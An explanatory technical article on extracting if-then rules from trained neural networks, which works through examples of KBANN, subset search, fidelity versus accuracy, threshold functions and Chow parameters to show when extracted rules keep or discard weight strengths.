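# Extracting rules from neural networks: what happens to the connection strengths

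## Neurons, weights and rules

Rule extraction is a family of methods for turning a trained neural network into logical statements that a person can read. A neural network consists of simple computing units, called neurons, joined by connections that each carry a number. Training adjusts these numbers until the network's outputs are close to the right ones on a set of examples. What the network has learned is stored in these numbers, often thousands of them, and nobody can read them like a sentence. But an engineer can read, dispute and correct a rule such as "if the gauge reads high and the valve is not open, then stop the pump".

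Rule extraction predates the current interest in explaining AI systems. In *Rule-Extraction Methods from Feedforward Neural Networks*, El Mekkaoui, Benabbou and Berrado (2023) reviewed 89 papers and dated the first method to 1988. They found that work surged in the 1990s, then declined, and has revived in recent years.

### One neuron

A neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a number, the weight of that input (or connection strength). It adds up the products, adds one more constant, the bias, and passes the total through a fixed function, the activation function. For inputs x₁ to xₙ with weights w₁ to wₙ, bias b and activation function f:

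output = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

An input with a positive weight counts towards the output, and one with a negative weight counts against it. The bias determines how large the total of the weighted inputs must be for the sum to rise above zero. Some authors subtract the bias instead of adding it, which makes it a threshold that the total must exceed. In a feedforward network, neurons are arranged in layers, and each layer's outputs are the next layer's inputs. The layers between the input and output layers are called hidden layers.

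Take a neuron with four inputs, A, B, C and D, each a number between 0 and 1, and call it neuron P. Its output is the truncated identity of 2A + B + C − D − 1. The truncated identity (or clipped ReLU) is the activation min(1, max(0, s)): it returns the sum s itself when s lies between 0 and 1, returns 0 for anything lower and returns 1 for anything higher. Three inputs show all three cases:

- A = 1, B = 1, C = 0, D = 0. The sum is 2 + 1 + 0 − 0 − 1 = 2, and the output is 1.
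- A = 0.5, B = 0.5, C = 0.2, D = 0.3. The sum is 1 + 0.5 + 0.2 − 0.3 − 1 = 0.4, and the output is 0.4.
- A = 0, B = 1, C = 0, D = 1. The sum is 0 + 1 + 0 − 1 − 1 = −1, and the output is 0.

Other activation functions would turn the same three sums into different outputs.

| Activation | Definition | s = 2 | s = 0.4 | s = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step | 1 if s > 0, otherwise 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Logistic | 1 / (1 + e^(−s)) | 0.88 | 0.60 | 0.27 |
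| ReLU (rectified linear unit) | max(0, s) | 2 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Truncated identity | min(1, max(0, s)) | 1 | 0.4 | 0 |

Because A has a weight of 2 in P, raising A from 0.5 to 0.6 at the input with output 0.4 raises the output to 0.6. Raising B by the same amount raises the output only to 0.5. A therefore moves the output twice as far as B does, as long as the sum stays between 0 and 1. Where the sum is already 2, lowering A from 1 to 0.9 does not change the output.

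### From sums to sentences

The usual way from arithmetic to logic is to allow only the inputs 0 and 1 and to read them as false and true. A is then a proposition. A literal is a proposition or its negation, so A is a literal and so is ¬D ("not D"). A conjunction joins literals with "and", written ∧, and is true only when every one of them is true. An if-then rule has a condition, usually a conjunction, and a conclusion; the literals in the condition are its antecedents. Here is a rule for neuron P:

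IF A ∧ ¬D THEN the output of P is true

With A = 1 and D = 0, the sum is 2 + B + C − 1, which is at least 1 whatever B and C are, so the output is 1. When several rules share a conclusion, they are joined by "or", so the conclusion holds if any one of them applies.

The rule is correct, although it omits the weight of 2 on A. That weight still matters, because with a weight of 1 the same condition could leave the sum at 0 and the rule would fail. The rule reflects the weight only by showing that A suffices without B or C, and it would be just as correct if the weight were 3 or 7. Methods of rule extraction differ in what they do with the weights. Some use them to decide which combinations of literals suffice and then discard them, while others keep them in the rule as a count, a confidence, a penalty or a degree of truth.

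Most extraction methods, as El Mekkaoui and colleagues note, deal with discrete inputs and outputs, so a continuous quantity usually has to be discretised first, meaning that its range is divided into classes. Reading values as true or false therefore requires a cutoff, which the weights don't determine. An output of 0.4 from neuron P is true if the cutoff is 0 but false if it is 0.5.

### Why people wanted rules

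The demand for rules came from expert systems, programs that store a specialist's knowledge as if-then rules and reason with them. In *Automated Generation of Connectionist Expert Systems For Problems Involving Noise and Redundancy*, Gallant (1987) reported wide agreement that questioning a human expert and debugging the resulting rules was the most difficult and expensive task in building such a system. He added that some problems have no expert to question. His alternative was the connectionist expert system ("connectionist" was the usual word at the time for work with neural networks). His program, MACIE, replaces the rule base with a trained network, which it stores as a matrix of integers.

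Gallant tried this on an invented lemonade factory with eight unreliable gauges and nine possible diagnoses (eight faults and normal running). In his sketch of a hand-written rule, if one hydrogen reading, or possibly both, indicates a problem, the system concludes that there is a hydrogen problem. He printed question marks in place of the rule's certainty factor. The network learned its numbers from examples instead. For the diagnosis "system functions correctly", a bad temperature reading has a weight of −7 and a bad taste reading has a weight of −1. On noisy test cases, the network scored about 810 out of 1,000, compared with about 513 for always naming the most frequent diagnosis. Gallant doubted that anyone could build a comparable system by hand, but he did not try, so the comparison with hand-written rules rests on his judgement.

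MACIE nonetheless justified its conclusions to the user with if-then rules, which Gallant found amusing because the knowledge base contained none. A small example of his shows where such rules come from. Three conclusions, G1, G2 and G3, compete, and the one with the highest weighted sum wins. There are three inputs, V1, V2 and V3, with +1 for true and −1 for false. The user has so far entered only V2, as true. The sum for G3 is 4 and the sum for G2 is −3, a gap of 7. V1 has a weight of 2 for G2 and 3 for G3, and V3 has weights of −5 and −4. The two missing values can therefore change the gap by at most 1 + 1 = 2, so G2 cannot win. The resulting rule, IF V2 THEN ¬G2, includes neither the 7 nor the 2, although it holds only because the gap is larger than the possible change.

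Zhou (2004), in *Rule Extraction*, traces the field to Gallant's routine for extracting propositional rules from a simple network. Towell and Shavlik, in *Interpretation of Artificial Neural Networks*, give two reasons for extracting rules: without explanations it is hard to be confident in a network that handles a real problem, and it is hard to transfer what one network has learned to a related task.

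### KBANN: writing rules into weights

Unlike Gallant's network, which began without rules, the system that Towell, Shavlik and Noordewier (1990) introduced in *Refinement of Approximate Domain Theories by Knowledge-Based Neural Networks* starts with a set of roughly correct rules. The system, KBANN (Knowledge-Based Artificial Neural Networks), writes these rules into a network as weights and trains the network on examples. A further step extracts the refined rules. In *A Framework for Combining Symbolic and Neural Learning*, Shavlik (1992) generalized this sequence into a scheme of insertion, refinement and extraction. In their history of the field, *Neural-Symbolic Computing*, d'Avila Garcez, Gori and colleagues (2019) describe KBANN as the first system that allowed both learning from background knowledge in a neural network and extracting knowledge from it.

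One of its test problems was the recognition of promoters, short stretches of DNA at which a cell starts to copy a gene. A few of the starting rules look like this, with positions counted along the strand:

- promoter IF contact ∧ conformation
- contact IF minus-35 ∧ minus-10
- minus-35 IF C at −37 ∧ T at −36 ∧ T at −35 ∧ G at −34 ∧ A at −33 ∧ C at −32

Minus-35 has three more rules, each with a different pattern of bases. KBANN translates each fact about the DNA into an input unit, each intermediate conclusion (contact, minus-35) into a hidden unit, and the final conclusion into the output unit. Each antecedent becomes a heavily weighted connection. KBANN sets the weights and biases so that the network at first responds exactly as the rules do (Towell and Shavlik, 1994, *Knowledge-Based Artificial Neural Networks*).

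Weights can do this if, for example, each of the six bases in the minus-35 rule has a weight of 10 and the unit's threshold is 55. If all six bases are right, the weighted inputs add up to 60, 5 above the threshold, and the logistic activation is 0.993. If only five are right, they add up to 50, 5 below the threshold, and the activation is 0.007. A negated antecedent gets a weight of −10 and doesn't change the threshold. For an "or", a threshold of 5 is enough because any single true input exceeds it.

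When several alternative rules lead to the same conclusion, KBANN first rewrites them so that each has its own hidden unit, and an "or" unit combines the results. If all four minus-35 patterns fed a single unit instead, half of one pattern and half of another could together pass the threshold, although neither was complete. To cover what the rules may have missed, KBANN then adds input units for features that an expert thinks relevant but the rules leave out, extra hidden units if the user wants them, and connections of weight zero between neighbouring levels. Finally, it adds a tiny random number to every weight, because perfect symmetry between units would hinder training.

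At this stage the weights hold no more information than the rules did. In the illustration, 10 stands for "required", −10 for "forbidden" and 0 for "not mentioned". Backpropagation, the standard procedure for adjusting weights to reduce error, then changes all of them. The weight for one base might end at 12 and its neighbour's at 3, a difference the original rules could not express. Shavlik says more generally that symbolic methods produce discrete combinations of features, while neural methods adjust continuous weightings of them.

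The starting rules need not be good. For promoters they classified only 50% of the examples correctly, and training improved on them. Shavlik also reports experiments in which Towell deliberately damaged a rule set. Adding irrelevant antecedents made the network worse than an ordinary one without any rules only after the set had grown by half, but removing a quarter of the antecedents did the same harm. KBANN is better at discarding wrong conditions than at finding missing ones. The trained promoter network had about 3,000 connections. To interpret it, Towell and Shavlik extracted M-of-N rules, which replace the weights with a count of satisfied conditions. *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks* (Towell and Shavlik, 1993) reports that these rules come close to the network's accuracy.

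### Reading the weights, or only the answers

By 1995 there were enough methods for a survey. In *Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules*, Andrews, Diederich and Tickle (1995) argued that trained networks might never reach their full potential without some way to explain their outputs. The classification they proposed is still in use, and its best-known division is by how much of the network's internal structure a method uses.

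Decompositional extraction uses the weights to find rules for each hidden and output neuron, then chains these rules to link the network's inputs to its outputs. The chaining works only if each hidden neuron stands for something true or false, so, according to El Mekkaoui and colleagues, these methods assume that hidden and output neurons have discrete activations after training. A neuron whose output hovers around 0.4, for example, does not meet this assumption.

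Pedagogical methods supply inputs to a network, record its outputs and look for rules that fit the pairs, without examining the inside of the network. One example is TREPAN, which Craven and Shavlik describe in *Extracting Tree-structured Representations of Trained Networks*. It queries a network and uses the outputs to build a decision tree, a branching series of tests that ends in a classification. Because pedagogical methods need only a model's outputs, they can work on any kind of model. Methods that examine the inside of the network but produce rules that relate inputs directly to outputs are called eclectic.

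Methods on either side of this division can keep or lose the 2. A decompositional method has direct access to the weight but may still discard it. A pedagogical method has no such access, but by feeding P graded inputs it could find that raising A by 0.1 moves the output by 0.2, and so recover the 2. If it tries only true and false inputs, P returns only zeros and ones, and the only evidence of the 2 is which combinations of inputs produce a one.

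### Four ways to judge extracted rules

The 1995 survey also set out four criteria for the quality of a rule set. Zhou gives the usual definitions:

- Accuracy is the share of test cases that the rules classify correctly.
- Fidelity is the share of test cases on which the rules and the network give the same answer.
- Consistency holds if rules from different training sessions of the network classify the test cases in the same way.
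- Comprehensibility is a matter of size: the number of rules, and the number of antecedents in each.

Accuracy and fidelity can differ even for neuron P. Its four inputs have sixteen true/false combinations. Suppose P is wrong on only one of them, outputting 0 when A and D are true and B and C are false, although the correct answer is "true". The crude rule "true if A, otherwise false" differs from P on two combinations. One is the combination that P gets wrong, where the rule is right. The other is B and C true with A and D false, where P correctly outputs 1 and the rule gives "false". The rule's fidelity is therefore 14/16, or 87.5%, and its accuracy is 15/16, or about 94%. A rule set that copied P on every combination would have a fidelity of 100% but the same accuracy, 15/16, because it would also copy P's mistake.

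Zhou argued more generally that wherever the network is wrong, a rule can agree with the network or with the correct answer but not both, so rules with perfect fidelity are exactly as accurate as the network. He concluded that researchers had confused two aims, and that they should ignore fidelity when they want an accurate, readable classifier and ignore accuracy when they want to understand a particular network. Fidelity is the relevant measure for studying what happens to the weights.

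Fuller and Wilson (2005), in *Comparing Methods to Extract the Knowledge from Neural Networks*, measured such a gap on 30,000 invented bank records whose class depended on a linear formula. The rules from one method, DIMLP, matched their network on every training record but were right on 81% of them, because the network was right on 81%. On held-out records, the rules matched the network 99.99% of the time and were right 80.8% of the time. The rules from a method by Fan and Li matched their network on 90% of the training records and were right on 88%. But Fan and Li's method used a different network, which was right about 96% of the time, so the difference in accuracy reflects the networks as much as the extraction.

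Fidelity can also miss changes in connection strengths, because it compares only the final classifications. If the weight on A in neuron P changes from 2 to 1.5, the output when A is true and everything else is false falls from 1 to 0.5. But if any output above 0 counts as true, all sixteen classifications stay the same, so a rule set with 100% fidelity to the old neuron also has 100% fidelity to the new one.

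## What makes an extraction qualitative or quantitative

An extraction is qualitative if the resulting rules give the combinations of literals that lead to a conclusion, with no number for how strongly they do so. It is quantitative if the rules keep strengths, either as numbers attached to them or as degrees of truth that they compute. This definition depends only on the result, so a method can do a lot of arithmetic with the weights and still be qualitative if no strengths remain in the final rules.

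### Two neurons with the same rules

Neuron Q has the same inputs and activation as P, but different weights. Its output is the truncated identity of 2.3A + 0.9B + 1.2C − 1.1D − 1.6. If any output above 0 counts as true, P and Q agree on all sixteen true/false inputs. Both are true on eight of them, and four conditions cover exactly these eight:

- A ∧ ¬D
- A ∧ B
- A ∧ C
- B ∧ C ∧ ¬D

A search through the combinations of inputs finds such conditions, and they are easy to check. When A and B are true, for example, the worst case is C false and D true. The sum is then 1 in P and 0.5 in Q, so both neurons are true. No literal can be dropped from any condition. A alone is not enough, for example, because the sum is 0 in P and −0.4 in Q when D is also true and B and C are false.

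The four rules describe both neurons correctly and completely on true/false inputs, so nobody could tell from the rules which neuron they came from. With graded inputs, the neurons differ. At A = B = 0.6 and C = D = 0, P's sum is 1.2 + 0.6 − 1 = 0.8 and Q's is 1.38 + 0.54 − 1.6 = 0.32, and each neuron outputs its sum. At A = 0.5, B = 0.3 and C = D = 0, P outputs 0.3 and Q outputs 0, so they disagree even on true or false.

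Even on true/false inputs, the outputs can differ before the cutoff is applied. For example, when only A is true, P outputs 1 and Q outputs 0.7.

### How authors use the words

Tran and d'Avila Garcez (2018) use "quantitative" in two senses in *Deep Logic Networks*. They extract confidence rules, which carry a number computed from the weights, and recommend them for representing "quantitative reasoning" in deep networks. In places they mean reasoning under uncertainty, including probabilistic inference. Elsewhere, "quantitative inference" means using the confidence values to decide which formula to extract. An extraction that used the values only for this purpose and then discarded them would be qualitative by the definition above. Confidence rules keep the values, so they are quantitative in either sense.

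In work on argumentation, "quantitative" describes the strengths of arguments. Potyka (2020), in *Interpreting Neural Networks as Quantitative Argumentation Frameworks*, treats a neural network as a graph of arguments that support or attack one another. His basic framework is quantitative because each argument has a strength between 0 and 1, even though the links between arguments have no numbers. He adds weights to the links in a further definition and calls the result "edge-weighted", a term that *Deep Arguing* (2026) also uses. Potyka's paper also circulates with "Gradual" instead of "Quantitative" in its title. *From Weighted Conditionals of Multilayer Perceptrons to Gradual Argumentation and Back* (2021) uses "weighted" and "gradual" instead for closely related graphs.

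"Qualitative" is not the standard term for the opposite of "quantitative" here. *Łukasiewicz Neural Networks Extended* (2026) describes Gallant's extracted rules as Boolean. It uses "qualitatively different" in the everyday sense, to mean that its own formulas are exact readings of a network rather than approximations. D'Avila Garcez and colleagues separate rule-based from formula-based representations, and the formulas in their examples carry weights. But they make this division mainly because one can infer any variable in a formula from the others, whereas one can infer only the conclusion with a KBANN-style network.

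In what follows, "quantitative" means that strengths remain in the result, whatever part numbers played in finding it.

### Threshold functions

A Boolean function assigns true or false to every combination of true/false inputs. It is a threshold function if, for some choice of weights and threshold, it is true exactly when the weighted sum of the inputs exceeds the threshold. P and Q compute the same threshold function. Machine learning researchers call these functions halfspaces, and voting theorists call them weighted majority games (De, Diakonikolas and colleagues, 2012, *Nearly optimal solutions for the Chow Parameters Problem*).

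Not every Boolean function is a threshold function. For example, no choice of weights and threshold can represent "exactly one of A and B". The function must be true when only one input is true, so each weight must exceed the threshold. It must be false when both inputs are false, which makes the sum 0, so the threshold can't be negative. The two weights together must then also exceed the threshold, so the output is true when A and B are both true, although it should be false.

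**Why integers are enough.** Any real weights can be replaced by integers without changing the function on true/false inputs. There are only finitely many such inputs, so the weights have some slack. In Q, the sum is at least 0.5 on every true case and at most −0.4 on every false one. Moving each of the four weights and the bias by less than 0.08 changes the sum by less than 0.4, which is too little to change any answer. Even if Q's weights had endless decimals, one could therefore round them to nearby fractions and multiply everything by a common denominator. Q's weights have one decimal place, so multiplying by 10 is enough:

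23A + 9B + 12C − 11D > 16

P's own much smaller integers also work, giving 2A + B + C − D > 1. In P, some false cases fall exactly on the threshold of 1, but raising the threshold to 1.5 leaves a margin there too.

**How large the integers must be.** The known bounds code true as +1 and false as −1. In this coding, with lower-case letters for the recoded inputs, the function that P and Q share is true when 2a + b + c − d > 0. For n inputs, as Håstad, in *On the size of weights for threshold gates*, recalls, integers no larger than

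2⁻ⁿ (n + 1)^((n+1)/2)

always suffice. He cites a 1971 book by Muroga as an early source. For four inputs the bound is about 3.5, so weights between −3 and 3 are enough. For sixteen inputs it is already about 439,000.

The proof starts with all weighted sums that have the right sign and an absolute value of at least 1 on every input. We choose one that equals +1 or −1 on as many inputs as possible. These equalities determine its coefficients, since otherwise we could shift the coefficients while preserving these equalities until the sum reached +1 or −1 on another input. The coefficients therefore solve a system of linear equations whose entries are all +1 or −1. Cramer's rule expresses them as ratios of determinants with the same denominator, and multiplying by that denominator leaves integers. Hadamard's inequality limits the absolute value of each determinant to (n + 1)^((n+1)/2), and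 a common factor of 2ⁿ cancels.

Håstad constructed a function that needs weights almost this large. When n is a power of 2, it requires weights of about 2^((n log₂ n)/2 − n), which differs from the upper bound only by a factor that grows more slowly than exponentially. According to *Improved Approximation of Linear Threshold Functions* (2009), an upper bound of this order had been known since at least 1961, and a matching lower bound took more than thirty years to find.

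De and colleagues proved that much smaller integer weights, growing only in proportion to √n, are enough if the function may be wrong on any fixed share of inputs, however small. In some neurons, then, most of the precision in the weights may matter only for a few unusual inputs.

Comparing P with Q took sixteen checks, but a neuron with 50 inputs would need more than a thousand trillion. Håstad (2025) notes in *Efficiently finding small representations for LTFs* that deciding whether two lists of weights give the same function is co-NP-complete, so nobody knows a fast method that works in every case. But he found a fast method for replacing very large weights with smaller ones that give the same function, although not necessarily the smallest.

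### Chow parameters

A threshold function can also be identified without any weights. In the coding with +1 and −1, its Chow parameters are n + 1 averages over all inputs: the average output and, for each input, the average of the output multiplied by that input. For P they are easy to count:

- The output is true on eight combinations and false on eight, so its average is 0.
- It agrees with A on 14 of the 16 combinations and disagrees on 2, which gives (14 − 2)/16 = 0.75.
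- It agrees with B on 10 and disagrees on 6, which gives 0.25. C has the same value.
- It agrees with D on 6 and disagrees on 10, which gives −0.25.

Chow proved in 1961 that no other Boolean function has the same parameters as a given threshold function. The five numbers 0, 0.75, 0.25, 0.25 and −0.25 therefore determine all sixteen answers.

Let s be the weighted sum minus the threshold, adjusted so that it is never zero. A threshold function f has the same sign as s on every input, so f × s is always the absolute value of s. Suppose another Boolean function g has the same Chow parameters. The average of g × s depends only on these parameters, so it must equal the average of f × s. But wherever g differs from f, g × s is negative and f × s is positive, and everywhere else the two products are equal. A single difference would make the average of g × s lower than that of f × s, so g and f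 must be the same function.

The theorem depends on f being a threshold function. For "exactly one of A and B", De and colleagues' example of a parity function in its smallest form, all the Chow parameters are 0, and the opposite function, "both or neither", has the same ones. Even for threshold functions, the parameters identify the function and not the weights: Q has the same five numbers as P. (Whether the function of a whole network determines its weights is a harder question.)

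### Influence, confidence, degree of truth and probability

A number in an extracted rule can describe how much an input matters, how strong the rule is or how true the conclusion is. None of these is automatically a probability. P and Q show the difference:

| Quantity | P | Q |
|---|---|---|
| Influence of A on the true/false answer (Chow parameter) | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Confidence of the rule with condition A ∧ B ∧ C ∧ ¬D | 1.25 | 1.375 |
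| Degree of truth of the output at A = B = 0.6, C = D = 0 | 0.8 | 0.32 |
| Probability of "true" if A and B are each true with probability 0.6, and C and D are false | 0.6 | 0.6 |

**Influence** is a property of an input. De and colleagues note that in voting theory a Chow parameter can represent a voter's influence on the outcome, if all combinations of votes are equally likely. Influence can differ from weight, as in P, where A has twice the weight of B but three times the influence. With graded inputs, a small change in A moves the output exactly twice as far as the same change in B, as long as P's sum stays between 0 and 1.

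**Confidence** belongs to a rule. The values in the table come from applying Tran and d'Avila Garcez's method to the two neurons. The method averages the absolute values of the weights and, in its basic form, leaves out the bias, so the confidence for P is (2 + 1 + 1 + 1)/4 = 1.25. A confidence above 1 can't be a probability or a degree of truth, and they extracted a rule with a confidence of 7.355 from a network trained on exclusive or. Confidence also doesn't measure how often the rule is right. Without its number, the rule for P would be "P is true if and only if A ∧ B ∧ C ∧ ¬D", which is correct on only nine of the sixteen true/false inputs.

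**Degree of truth** describes how true a proposition is in a particular case. If a tank is known to be 60% full, "the tank is full" can be called true to degree 0.6. Q's rule has the higher confidence, but Q's output has the lower degree of truth at the input in the table, mainly because Q's bias is lower.

**Probability** concerns uncertainty about which case holds. If a sealed tank is full with probability 0.6 and otherwise empty, "the tank is full" is either completely true or completely false. In the last row of the table, both neurons are true exactly when A is true, since C and D are false and B alone is not enough. Each neuron is therefore true with probability 0.6, however A and B are related. Reading the two inputs of 0.6 as degrees of truth gives 0.8 and 0.32 instead.

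Authors often do not distinguish between these meanings. In Tran and d'Avila Garcez's image experiments, the brightness of a pixel, the number on a rule and the value computed for a conclusion are all confidence values. Potyka writes that a classifier's output could correspond to the model's confidence that an example belongs to a class, which is confidence about a case, not a rule. *Generation of Explicit Knowledge from Empirical Data* suggests adapting its extracted rules to different situations by interpreting their intermediate values as certainty factors, as probabilities or in other ways. But the number alone does not justify any of these interpretations. In the example above, treating P's 0.8 as a probability would give an error of 0.2.

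### Hard cases

An M-of-N rule, such as "true if at least two of A, B and C are true", is qualitative, even though its count may come from the weights. The rule contains a number, but it is only a shorter way of writing (A ∧ B) ∨ (A ∧ C) ∨ (B ∧ C). The 2 determines which combinations suffice and does not assign a strength to any of them. *Layerwise symbolic knowledge extraction from deep neural networks* (Odense, 2019), for example, builds an M-of-N method on top of an algorithm that extracts confidences, but the resulting count is still not a strength.

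To make rules such as "If A is big and D is small, the output is big" precise enough to check, Wurm (2025), in *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks*, interprets them as statements about direction: if A does not fall and D does not rise, the output does not fall. With B and C fixed, this holds for P, Q and every other neuron of this kind in which A has a positive weight and D a negative one. Although "big" and "small" sound quantitative, the rule is qualitative because it keeps the signs of the weights but not their sizes.

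A rule with a **certainty factor**, such as "IF A THEN true, with certainty 0.875", is quantitative because the number expresses how strongly the condition supports the conclusion. But the number may not reflect the size of the weights. P is true on seven of the eight combinations in which A is true, so its certainty is 7/8, or 0.875. Q is true on the same seven, so its rule gets the same number. A certainty factor calculated from these true/false answers can't distinguish two neurons that share a Boolean function, but one calculated from the weights can.

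The rule "IF 2A + B + C − D > 1 THEN true" has a yes-or-no conclusion, but its condition contains a weighted sum with all of P's weights. Wurm calls such rules oblique because the boundary they draw through the space of inputs can be slanted instead of parallel to an axis. Whether the rule is qualitative or quantitative depends on which inputs it covers. On true/false inputs it is qualitative, because it is just another way to write the four conditions that P and Q share, and Q's weights would work equally well. Wurm likewise drops the distinction between oblique and ordinary propositional rules for networks that work entirely with zeros and ones.

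The coefficients matter when the inputs are graded. At A = 0.5, B = 0.3 and C = D = 0, P's condition holds and Q's fails, so the rule is quantitative for graded inputs. But it keeps only the proportions between the weights. Doubling every number in the rule gives 4A + 2B + 2C − 2D > 2, which is an equivalent condition, but a neuron with doubled weights and bias would output 0.8 at the input where P outputs 0.4.

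## Boolean rules found by searching combinations of inputs

The most direct way to turn a neuron into rules is to search for sets of inputs that are enough to make it fire, that is, to make its output count as true whatever the other inputs are. El Mekkaoui and colleagues call these methods subset-type algorithms. The algorithms are decompositional because they use the weights to find the sufficient sets, but qualitative because they then make each set the condition of a rule and discard the weights.

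### Searching the weights of one neuron

Neuron P fires when 2A + B + C − D − 1 is above 0. On true/false inputs this sum is a whole number, so the condition is the same as 2A + B + C − D ≥ 2. The negative weight complicates the search, because D can cancel what the other inputs contribute. But the literal ¬D equals 1 − D, so −D can be replaced by ¬D − 1. Moving the constant to the other side gives:

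2A + B + C + ¬D ≥ 3

Now every literal counts towards firing. The worst case for a set of literals is that all the others are false and contribute nothing. A set is therefore sufficient exactly when its own weights add up to 3 or more, and the search can go through the sets by size:

- One literal: A has a weight of 2 and the others have 1, so none is enough.
- Two literals: A reaches 3 with any of the others, which gives A ∧ B, A ∧ C and A ∧ ¬D. The pairs without A reach only 2.
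- Three literals: B ∧ C ∧ ¬D reaches 3. Every other set of three contains a pair that is already sufficient, so the search skips it.
- Four literals: the only set contains sufficient sets, and the search ends.

These are the four rules that P shares with Q. The search examined 11 of the 15 non-empty sets. The rules' conditions are prime implicants, meaning that each is sufficient, but dropping any literal would make it insufficient.

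SUBSET, the method that Towell and Shavlik use as a baseline for their own M-of-N rules, first collects sets of positively weighted inputs whose total weight exceeds the threshold when no negatively weighted input is active. In P, where 2A + B + C − D must exceed 1, these include A alone, A with B, A with C, and B with C. For each set, SUBSET then finds which negatively weighted inputs must be false. A alone reaches 2, but D would bring it down to 1, so the rule needs ¬D. A and B together reach 3, so their rule needs no condition on D. If the search stopped at the smallest positive sets, it would find A but miss A ∧ B, which is sufficient even when D is true.

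*Rule Learning by Searching on Adapted Nets* (Fu, 1991) had introduced the KT algorithm, a method of the same family for networks with one or several layers, and tried it on detecting wind shear with infrared sensors. KT produces disconfirming rules as well as confirming ones. A disconfirming rule gives a condition under which the neuron does not fire. P's four literals have a total weight of 5, so if the false ones account for at least 3, the true ones can reach at most 2, which is too little for P to fire. The disconfirming conditions are therefore ¬A ∧ ¬B, ¬A ∧ ¬C, ¬A ∧ D and ¬B ∧ ¬C ∧ D. These are the confirming conditions with each literal negated, but the two lists match in this way only because 3 is just over half of 5, and they would not if the neuron had a higher or lower threshold.

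According to *Understanding the data*, an online overview of extraction methods, KT restricts the depth of its search and uses the weights to limit the search tree. In P, for example, a search that has ruled out both A and B can stop, because C and ¬D together reach only 2.

### How the cost grows

A neuron with n true/false inputs has 2ⁿ possible sets of inputs. The promoter network that Towell and Shavlik studied has 228 input units, so a hidden neuron connected to all of them has about 4 × 10⁶⁸ sets. Towell and Shavlik therefore describe SUBSET as exponential in the number of links to each neuron.

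Even a perfect search can't avoid a long answer. Take a neuron with 20 inputs of equal weight that fires when at least ten are true. Every choice of ten inputs is a prime implicant, so there are 184,756 rules with ten literals each, and leaving out any one of them would lose a case. (An M-of-N rule states the same thing in one line.)

Most methods cut the search by limiting the length of the conditions. With 50 inputs and at most three literals per condition, only 20,875 sets need checking. Burkhardt, Brugger and colleagues (2020) point out in *Rule Extraction from Binary Neural Networks with Convolutional Rules for Model Validation* that an algorithm by Tsukimoto runs in polynomial time only if the number of literals per condition is fixed, and that the other search algorithms they review take exponential time. Another shortcut is to consider only combinations that occur in the data. Saito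 and Nakano used both limits in a medical expert system as early as 1988.

Such limits can make the search miss rules. If the search on P stops at two literals, it finds three rules and misses B ∧ C ∧ ¬D. The three rules are still sound, meaning that P fires whenever one of their conditions holds, but they are incomplete because they cover only seven of the eight combinations on which P fires.

Another approach prunes the search without losing anything. In *Symbolic Knowledge Extraction from Trained Neural Networks* (2001), d'Avila Garcez, Broda and Gabbay put the input combinations in a partial order. Once every literal has a positive weight, making one more literal true can never stop a neuron from firing. If a combination fires, so does every combination with additional true literals. If it fails, so does every combination with fewer. For P, eight checks therefore settle all sixteen combinations:

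- P fires when only A and B are true, only A and C, only A and ¬D, or only B, C and ¬D. Everything above these combinations also fires.
- P fails when only A is true, only B and C, only B and ¬D, or only C and ¬D. Everything below these combinations also fails.

Comparing the sizes of the weights further reduces the number of checks, to four. B, C and ¬D have the same weight, so if A ∧ B suffices, A ∧ C and A ∧ ¬D do too.

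The ordering works for a whole network if raising an input always pushes the output in the same direction. D'Avila Garcez, Broda and Gabbay call such networks regular, and prove that their extraction method is sound and complete for them. In other networks, raising an input may raise the output through one hidden neuron and lower it through another. The method divides these networks into regular parts, extracts rules from each and combines the rules. The combined rules are still sound but may be incomplete.

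A single neuron has only one smallest set of rules, which consists of all its prime implicants, so a long enough search will find it. Networks in general pose a deeper obstacle than the number of sets. Golea (1996), in *On the Complexity of Rule Extraction from Neural Networks and Network Querying*, proved that finding the smallest equivalent set of rules for a trained feedforward network is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. The problem is hard because neurons can compute "and", "or" and "not", so a network can represent any Boolean formula. If the formula is true for every input, the smallest rule set is a single rule without conditions. A fast way to find smallest rule sets would therefore also reveal whether any given formula is always true, which is a standard hard problem.

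### Chaining rules through hidden layers

To link inputs to outputs, a decompositional method replaces each hidden neuron in a rule with the conditions under which that neuron fires, or, if the neuron is negated, the conditions under which it does not fire. A rule that requires three hidden neurons, each with four alternative conditions, can turn into as many as 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 rules.

It also assumes that a hidden neuron outputs exactly 1 when it fires and 0 when it doesn't. Suppose a hidden neuron Q and another true/false input, E, both feed into a neuron R. R's output is the truncated identity of 2Q + E − 1.5, so R fires when 2Q + E exceeds 1.5. If the search treats Q as true or false, Q alone is enough to make R fire, but E alone is not. The search returns the rule IF Q THEN R, and substitution turns it into four rules, one for each of the conditions that Q shares with P.

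Some of these rules are wrong. When only A is true, Q outputs 0.7, so R receives 2 × 0.7 = 1.4 and does not fire, although the condition A ∧ ¬D holds. The same happens when only A, B and D are true and when only B and C are true, because Q then outputs 0.5. The rules are wrong on these three of the 32 true/false inputs, so their fidelity is 29/32, about 91%.

With P in place of Q, the chained rules would be right on all 32 inputs. P's sum is always a whole number on true/false inputs, so its output is exactly 0 or 1. P and Q have the same Boolean rules, but whether those rules can be chained depends on the discarded weights. A logistic hidden neuron never outputs exactly 0 or 1, so chained rules can wrongly predict that the next neuron fires or that it doesn't. For example, two hidden neurons that each output 0.4 both count as false with a cutoff of 0.5, but together they may be enough to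 make the next neuron fire.

One remedy is to change the network. El Mekkaoui and colleagues report methods that replace the activation function with a step function, make it steeper, or restrict activations during training. The first two can change the network's outputs, so the rules may describe a slightly different network from the one that was trained.

D'Avila Garcez, Broda and Gabbay keep the trained activations but assume that a true hidden neuron contributes only the lowest value that counts as true. If that value is 0.5 for Q, then 2Q is only 1, and Q no longer suffices for R without E. The rule becomes IF Q ∧ E THEN R, which is sound and can therefore be trusted whenever it applies. But it misses five inputs on which R fires with E false, such as the one where only A and B are true. Its fidelity is 27/32, or about 84%, which is lower than that of the unsound rules, so soundness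 does not guarantee closer agreement with the network.

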